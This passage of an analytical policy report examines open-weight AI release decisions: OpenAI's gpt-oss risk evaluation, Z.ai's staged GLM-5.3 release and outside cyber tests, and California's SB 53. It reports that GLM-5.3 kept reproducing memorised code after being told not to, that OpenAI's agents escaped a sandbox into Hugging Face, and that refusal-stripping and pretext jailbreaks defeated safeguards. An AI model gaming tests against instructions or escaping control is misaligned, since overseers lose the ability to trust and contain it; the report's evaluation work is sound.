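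The comparison with o3 is of limited reassurance because OpenAI can block people who misuse o3 but not those who misuse gpt-oss. If the two models are equally capable, gpt-oss is therefore more dangerous. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods, also describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before it released gpt-oss.

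OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and gave it web search but tested the three Chinese models as released, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This strengthens the marginal-risk argument, though the argument is weakest on the unpublished protocols, where even the released gpt-oss, without web search, did significantly better than its open-weight rivals.

### A baseline that moves

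An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date whenever another company publishes a model, as happened during OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through. On the practical-knowledge test, the retrained gpt-oss scored 7 points higher than DeepSeek but only 1.1 points higher than Kimi K2, so the release of Kimi K2 removed most of gpt-oss's apparent contribution. The new models did not have this effect on the two protocol tests, where DeepSeek remained the closest to gpt-oss in score.

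It is reasonable to count this in OpenAI's favour, because if an attacker can already download Kimi K2, withholding an equally capable model protects hardly anyone. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is very hard to estimate.

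Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and a limit fixed in advance would reveal this. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of some dangerous skill, and each new release adds three points. The seventh release would score 61%. If everyone had agreed beforehand that 60% was too dangerous to publish, that release would not have gone ahead.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes the two ways of measuring marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is fixed, for instance at the technology of 2023, so the seventh developer would have to account for all the risk above that level. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous ones are released. The paper finds that companies don't consistently state which baseline they use.

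Even a single comparison with a competitor's model can mislead. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second risky model may do damage even if it is no more capable than the first. An attacker may also combine two models with different strengths. A company may also misjudge a competitor's model, though this is less of a problem with open weights because anyone can download and test them.

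Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers consider only marginal risk, a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any one large step. An absolute limit on risk would prevent this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advises companies and regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk at all, and Wallace and colleagues agree that developers must consider absolute risk too. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

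OpenAI did have such a limit for gpt-oss, since it checked the model against the High threshold as well as against rival models. But the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

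### What the reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its methods before the release. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and met the study's researchers for an hour. At first the draft contained results for o4-mini, which OpenAI had used to try out the method, but not for gpt-oss.

The company also required each of the reviewers' recommendations to concern catastrophic risk, to either improve the elicitation or add a test, and to be feasible within 14 working days. These limits kept the review practical, but they ruled out proposals for slower or more expensive investigations.

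The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. The most useful change was to the testing on protocol errors. METR had noticed that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on the one using published protocols, so much depended on that test. OpenAI found that an earlier version of it had overestimated the models, so it retested all of them. It also added the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers the models could not have found online.

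It declined three urgent recommendations:

- One was to let the model make several attempts at each step and choose the best, in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain.
- Another was to drop the published-protocol test from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it measured something no other test did. Dropping it would also have removed the only one of the original four on which o3 was below the experts.
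- The last was to measure how much an open model could help an attacker by answering what closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

The reply to the last recommendation is reasonable about the tests but leaves a gap in the argument. An attacker with access to both kinds of model would use the open one for the requests that the closed one refuses. The risk from that use is close to the marginal risk that OpenAI wanted to estimate, and harmless stand-ins can't measure it well.

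By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of METR's 17 recommendations and partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outside experts can therefore see that gpt-oss scored 28.2% on the published protocols, but not what score would have led OpenAI to a different conclusion. The value of an absolute limit depends on publishing it, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret threshold has changed.

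The reviewers could not have stopped the release. They made recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, and METR was not asked to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, but for gpt-oss readers know what changed as a result. METR had compared the draft study with the published version to describe how OpenAI responded on the thresholds, and it removed this comparison because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR reports that its conclusions stayed the same, but the comparison concerned the one urgent recommendation that it thought OpenAI had not finished addressing.

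### A standard of OpenAI's own

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations whose proposal for graded release came out the same year, object to this process in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They argue that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, relied on its own framework and decided without external oversight. They want shared standards for when a developer may publish weights.

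The objection about oversight is right if oversight means the power to block a release. Three outside reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, set their terms and made the release decision. Governments could not have done much more. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. The complaint about a moving target applies fully to the marginal comparison but only partly to the test against the High threshold.

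In OpenAI's defence, few developers of open-weight models had published anything comparable. Özcan and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting similar evaluations. Critics could attack OpenAI's reasoning in detail only because it had published so much of it. But comparing OpenAI with less careful companies is a poor way to judge whether the release was safe, for the same reason that comparing gpt-oss with their models is.

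Later evidence suggests that the test scores may have overstated how useful gpt-oss was. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* collects early reports from users, who found the model good at the kinds of reasoning it was built for but often poor with tools and short of general knowledge. This is consistent with OpenAI's own card, which reports that gpt-oss-120b, without web search, answered 16.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly. Laboratory advice from a model that invents facts is unreliable, particularly for a novice who can't spot the mistakes. Wallace and colleagues had listed this problem among the factors their scores did not capture.

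Zhang finds the same study more worrying, because the best models, open and closed, were within five points of the experts on practical knowledge. Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker's skills, money, equipment and time before they test. OpenAI did some of this, but METR was not asked to consider a richer actor. For example, a biology company could retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the result, which someone with far less money could use as a starting point.

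At least one other developer has taken up the principle behind the exercise. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, and the social enterprise Concordia AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which counts retraining by malicious users among the main risks of open release. OpenAI had held gpt-oss to the same High standard as its hosted models, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that the capability levels that trigger concern should be lower for open-weight models, because the developer can't add protection later. They don't specify how much lower, and they note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open weights.

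## GLM-5.3: weights released in stages

Three months before Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework, Z.ai tried a more cautious way of releasing weights. On August 14, 2026, the company, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks. During that time, selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards.

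### The partners' test

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 mainly by publishing smaller versions first. Z.ai staged access to a single model, so its partners could examine the same system that everyone would later download. But Z.ai's process took less than two weeks, compared with OpenAI's nine months. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the publication of the weights to August 25, three days before Z.ai's deadline. If the partners started on the day of the announcement, they had seven weekdays to examine the model.

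Z.ai appears to have published no account of what the partners found, how much access they had, or whether Z.ai changed anything in response. After the review of gpt-oss, METR could at least list which of its recommendations OpenAI had followed. Outsiders know that a test of GLM-5.3 was planned, but they can't use it as evidence that the release was safe.

The company said more about its models' usefulness. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical, so it is unclear how many were serious.

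### The model card and the licence

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, is mostly a table of scores with long footnotes on how the company ran the tests. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text. The card describes the model's hacking skills as "emergent" and says they developed faster than Z.ai expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise such tasks, so only the speed can have surprised the company.

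| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws, in 1,507 tasks | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a working attack on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Tasks solved out of 869, with the longer time limit | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

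Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 the state of the art on CyberGym, but its lead over Fable 5 is 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.8 points for a single run of 1,507 tasks. According to the card, Z.ai tested Fable 5 "w/ fallback", so a weaker Claude model may have answered some requests. The other two tests are more informative, and show that GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at turning a flaw into an attack, but still well behind the best American models.

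The footnotes are good by the standards of the field. They give the number of tasks, the software around the model and the limits on its internet access. They also show that Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for each model's usual speed, so the limits don't correspond to actual hours. A reader who missed that footnote could easily, and wrongly, compare the result with someone else's six-hour test.

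The card contains almost no safety information. It gives no refusal rates, no results for a version with the refusals removed and no tests of biological knowledge. A programmer choosing a model could learn a lot from it, and an expert judging Z.ai's decision would learn that the model could be dangerous, but the card doesn't explain why the company thought it acceptable to publish.

The card lists the model's size as 753 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The larger model has its own licence, which noze describes as close to the MIT licence except for a clause that applies above $10 billion, presumably affecting only very large companies.

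Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows that anyone could download the weights without applying or proving their identity, and that they had been downloaded more than 440,000 times by early September. Far fewer people can have run the model on their own machines, since the weights take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, but anyone can rent suitable hardware.

### What outsiders measured

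The first government assessment came 23 days after the weights were released, on September 17. CAISI, the US testing body, combined results from several hacking benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 was more capable at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI estimated the model was about four months behind the American frontier.

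CAISI's combined score works like a chess rating. According to the GLM-5.2 assessment from NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, a model that solves a task one time in five has odds of 1 to 4. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, so it solves the task about 71% of the time.

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the model significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic had reasons to find GLM-5.3 dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and had justified its restrictions on Mythos by predicting that a model like this would soon appear. But its findings on the model's skills broadly matched CAISI's, and anyone with enough hardware can download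 the model and repeat the tests.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (13.7%). These figures are much lower than the 54.4% on Z.ai's card because Anthropic counted only finished attacks, while Z.ai gave credit for getting part of the way. The standard error of the difference between the two models is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

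which gives a 95% margin of about 4.6 points. The observed difference is only 1.5 points, so the test does not establish that Mythos Preview is better. Nor does it establish that the two are equal, since GLM-5.3 could plausibly be six points worse or three points better. The benchmark contains only 41 flaws, all in one piece of software, so 410 attempts amount to about ten for each flaw. The result might be different for other programs.

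Anthropic's staff also used the model as an attacker might. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. This took the model a day and required less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller Flash version built an attack from two flaws already public, which took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show that the benchmark scores reflect a real ability to build attacks, but each is a single case in which a skilled person used the model, so neither shows how often a novice would succeed.

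In October the security laboratory Irregular, which had also tested GPT-6 Astra, published results for 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models had done much better in separate tests, with one completing 9 of 10 scenarios and another 12 of 12. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* identifies the first as GPT-6 Astra and cautions that the tests were not identical.

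Irregular's other finding casts some doubt on the scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already worked out. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw without being good at finding flaws in unfamiliar code. CyberGym also uses known flaws, and Z.ai's precautions there, such as removing the project history and limiting internet access, can't remove what a model memorized in training. Irregular has seen closed models use memory in the same way, so comparisons between models may still hold even if all the scores are too high.

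Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did it anyway and got the right answers. An assessor who checked only the answers would have recorded a success, even though the model had broken the rule that made the test meaningful.

### Which findings needed the weights

Testers did not need the weights to get most of these results. Anyone who can send prompts to GLM-5.3 and give it tools can count how many attacks it completes. Irregular tested the published weights, but it could have run the same scenarios through a hosted service. The weights mainly gave testers more freedom, since Z.ai could neither see their questions nor veto their reports.

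In tests of the model's safeguards, a plainly malicious request failed, but the model complied 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers gave an innocent-sounding reason for it. This test needed only ordinary access. Interfering with the model's written reasoning raised the figure to 92%, but that requires more control than a chat window gives. A version the researchers had altered to weaken its refusals complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration cut refusals from more than 90% to about 2% and 3%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed much the same.

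Only someone with the weights could have measured that last effect, which matters most for the decision to publish them. Outside developers released similar altered versions within days of the launch, so many users never faced the original refusals. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude. This fairly describes what an attacker can do with each product, but it doesn't test their refusal training under the same conditions, because nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners can alter Claude's weights.

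Even Anthropic's altered version was probably not the worst case. Kumari describes a model with weakened refusals, but doesn't say the researchers also trained it further in hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai's own post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, so further training by others might also raise GLM-5.3's.

An earlier assessment showed that governments can measure a model's cyber capabilities before its weights are released. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with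 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes produced this in a week, four days before Moonshot's deadline. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, so their overall estimate for Kimi K3 relied on one benchmark and had an unusually wide margin of error. They also found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks, which made it less important to test an altered version, though they would have been much less certain about a model with stronger refusals.

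GLM-5.2 was closer to that situation. NIST found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run the model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

### How far open models trail

Developers and governments often express the gap between open and closed models in months. An assessor finds when the leading closed models reached an open model's score, then counts the time between the releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar calculation for GLM-5.3 using an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI, which also has an index of general ability. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek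 V4 Pro in April and put it eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Assessor | Open-weight model | What the score covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 |
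| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | The best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |

The two indexes combine different tests, so it is not surprising that they disagree about GLM-5.3. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro also differ with the tests used. CAISI put it eight months behind overall, but AISI found that it matched a closed model only five months older on separate hacking tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly overstate their lag. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lag in hacking, but the difference between four and six months is too uncertain to base policy on.

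A lag measured in months can also be a misleading measure of the gap in ability. Suppose that closed models gain 10 points every six months and the best open model is 10 points behind, a lag of six months. If closed models begin to gain 10 points every three months, the lag falls to three months even if the open model is still 10 points behind.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and in July it could not predict whether open models would repeat them. The next month, GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Software maintainers who got Anthropic's reports of flaws in the spring therefore had a few months to fix them before a similar tool was free to download. By late May, few of the fixes were known to be finished.

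A model's strength matters less to an attacker than whether it will help with an attack. The American models in CAISI's comparison included some available only to vetted users. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than GLM-5.3, but its standard version rarely writes code to exploit a flaw. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been the best tool available to a criminal whom OpenAI and Anthropic would not approve, even though it was months behind. The marginal risk of publishing it depended on both the capabilities of hosted models and how well their safeguards worked.

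Price matters too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker, or a defender with a small budget, could make about 70 with DeepSeek.

### What defenders and researchers gained

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a way to give defenders the same tools as attackers. The company launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Open-source maintainers can have a GLM model check their projects. These services don't require publishing the weights. Anthropic offered something similar through Project Glasswing while keeping its model on its own servers.

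The weights help most when a defender can't or won't use another company's service. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face earlier in the year, Hugging Face's staff investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models prevented those models from helping. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also keep its source code and records private, and no provider can withdraw the model partway through the work. In the summer, a US government order temporarily cut off access for Anthropic's customers.

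Releasing the weights gave researchers an advanced model whose internals they could study. AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, does research that requires weights. The release also made Z.ai unusually open to criticism. A direct competitor tested Z.ai's best model however it liked and published embarrassing results without asking permission, which Z.ai could not have done with Mythos.

These benefits are substantial, but several would have survived a longer delay. Z.ai could have given the weights or a hosted version to more defenders first, and a researcher studying the model's internals would have lost only a few weeks. Incident responders who urgently needed a model without restrictions already had GLM-5.2.

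### Green, yellow and red

The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI sorts open-weight models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has altered for harmful use | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take protective measures | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or offers only a hosted service while it considers publishing the weights |
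| Red | The model crosses a set limit, for example on cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer do much, and hosting sites, software companies and governments have to respond instead.

Tse and colleagues want lower limits for open weights than for hosted models. For example, the imaginary chatbot that breaks into 13 of 20 practice servers might belong in the yellow zone if it ran only on the company's own machines, where identity checks, filters and account monitoring would reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A downloaded copy would have none of these safeguards, so the same test result might put the model in the red zone.

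Another reason is that publishing the weights makes them available to every kind of user at once. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Most people could not remove a large model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else. A developer must therefore judge an open-weight model by what the most capable of these groups could do with it, not by what the typical user could.

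The limits also depend on how well society can cope, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders of synthetic DNA, so a model may be safe to publish in a well-prepared society but too dangerous in another. This is sensible in principle but awkward for open weights, because a file on Hugging Face reaches prepared and unprepared countries on the same day. The framework combines its factors through a "holistic judgment" without numbers, so two companies could place the same model in different zones without either clearly breaking a rule.

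### Whether the delay was enough

Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release in practice, so it is reasonable to compare it with the framework. But the framework did not exist in August, so it would be unfair to accuse Z.ai of breaking it.

They write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's statement of August 14, the day it announced the plan. In the part that traeai reproduces, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and explained what its partners would do. A statement of intent can't show that the evaluations were finished or what they found. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai and may well know, but they did not include this information.

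The framework treats worst-case tests as a necessary step before an open release. It also calls for detailed model cards, evaluation data, and audits with full access to the weights. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 has no safety results, and neither the card nor the announcement shows that Z.ai did worst-case tests or full-access audits. The partners worked in "controlled settings", which could mean anything from a chat window to full access to the weights.

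Eleven days could have been enough for a first estimate of GLM-5.3's skills, since the two institutes needed only a week to establish roughly how dangerous Kimi K3 was. But it was short for a deeper assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days even for minor updates, nearly three times what Z.ai's partners can have had. OpenAI allowed up to 14 working days just to carry out its reviewers' suggestions on gpt-oss. If Z.ai had waited another month, it could have read CAISI's assessment before releasing the weights, a step it could not reverse.

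The delay could also have given software makers time to repair the flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, even if the partners learned nothing new about the model. But many maintainers were already struggling with reports from Project Glasswing, and it is hard to believe that they repaired a large share of the 2,436 flaws in 11 days.

It is also unclear which zone Z.ai would have chosen. It held the model back for testing, which suggests yellow, but then published the weights for anyone to download, which suggests green. Green requires the risk to be acceptable even from altered versions. Z.ai knew that people would alter the model, since it acknowledged in August that it could not control what they did with it. If its tests had shown that altered versions were acceptably safe, publishing those tests would have been the obvious way to answer Anthropic.

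This uncertainty comes partly from the framework, which allows staged release in the yellow zone without specifying what must change before the final stage. A developer could wait two weeks, learn nothing, publish the weights and still call the release staged. A better rule would specify, before testing begins, which result would stop the release, since otherwise the waiting period only postpones the risk.

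It also gives conflicting recommendations on outside review. One passage calls for full-access audits of open-weight models in general, but another reserves the most intensive checks, including a third-party audit, for releases that exceed the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was stronger than any earlier open-weight model but several months behind the best closed models, so under the second passage it might not have been audited.

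The framework supports what happened in August on one point, since it recommends testing a model again whenever its developer changes the post-training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a company that looked only at the base might have skipped new tests and missed a rise from 39 to 130 solved tasks on ExploitGym.

### Responsibility after release

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when people alter an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and they leave the question open. Suppose someone removes GLM-5.3's refusals and uploads the altered model, a site hosts it, and a stranger uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The attacker is plainly guilty, but it is less clear what the model's developer, the person who altered it and the hosting site owe the hospital.

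Z.ai can argue that it built refusals into the model, that somebody else removed them, and that makers of general tools aren't usually held responsible for crimes committed with them. The standard MIT licence, which GLM-5.3's resembles, also disclaims the author's liability, but it doesn't bind a hospital that never accepted it. Blaming whoever removed the refusals is also a weak defence when the removal is easy and predictable. Altered versions appeared within days, and the framework that Z.ai helped to write treats such changes as a normal consequence of publishing weights.

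Anthropic puts most of the responsibility on developers and governments. It wants safeguards on models with advanced hacking skills, and independent government tests of sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Both would be much more effective before publication. But Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of extra training can often undo current safeguards, so demanding lasting ones may amount to demanding that developers not publish a model's weights. Anthropic would benefit commercially from having fewer free rivals, which is a reason to examine its proposal carefully but not to dismiss it.

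The framework instead relies on everyone along the chain, including the companies that adapt, host and build on a model. Hosting sites are the most promising, since they can remove an altered version or ask for identification before a download. These controls are unreliable, though, because people who upload new versions often drop the original's restrictions on use, and a removed file may already be on thousands of machines. It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it could still have prevented. The person who removes the model's refusals would be responsible for doing so, and the hosting site for ignoring a version it knows to be dangerous. Only the developer could have tested an altered version before anyone else had a copy, so the developer would be responsible for releasing the weights without that test.

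## Laws that require disclosure and review

Before 2026, no American law required an AI developer to publish a system card, so a company could legally release a model with a late card or none. California's SB 53 changed this for the largest models on January 1, 2026. Other rules give officials more information than they give the public, and a few have an independent reviewer check the evidence.

| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Independent check |
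|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Risk summaries on internal use; reports of serious incidents | None required |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where it is needed | The full risk report; technical documentation | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of serious incidents | None required |
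| Illinois's SB 315 | A safety framework | Reports of serious incidents | A yearly audit from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing required | Early access to the model itself | The government's own tests |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For example, the law would cover a model that took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train initially and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

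A developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new model. Deploying a model means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, unless the main purpose is evaluation. If Claude Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, Anthropic therefore had to publish a report by the day the Glasswing partners got access, but not when METR tested the model. Publishing a model's weights also counts as deployment, but the law doesn't require extra tests for it.

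Every frontier developer has to state the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. All of this can go in a system card. These requirements are modest, because a summary can leave out how many questions a test had and how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities, and a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

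Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deployment and protects its weights, but the company chooses the thresholds itself.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The definition therefore seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model step by step, although this kind of misuse was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos.

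The law lets a developer disregard dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model, so a company can't excuse its chatbot's advice on weapons just because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these summaries or incident reports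 through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised incident totals once a year.

Only the attorney general can seek a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 17.5 hours. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes nothing faces no fine under it.

### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

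The first public accusation that a company had violated California's AI safety law came in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at this rating against misconduct by the model itself, such as sabotage, and that OpenAI had apparently not added them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work this independently.

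OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because ambiguous promises are harder to enforce than precise ones. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI's framework and safety report were both public. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had no duty to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. However, the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this materially increases catastrophic risk. It exempts tests designed to draw out that behaviour,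 but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exemption may not apply. For this provision to cover the incident, the agents must also have deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires.

On November 16 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both of which are much broader than AI safety. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

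According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office says this count may be incomplete because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish such a count. Unlike an ordinary reader, an investigator can at least ask a company for what it left out of its card.

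### The EU Code of Practice
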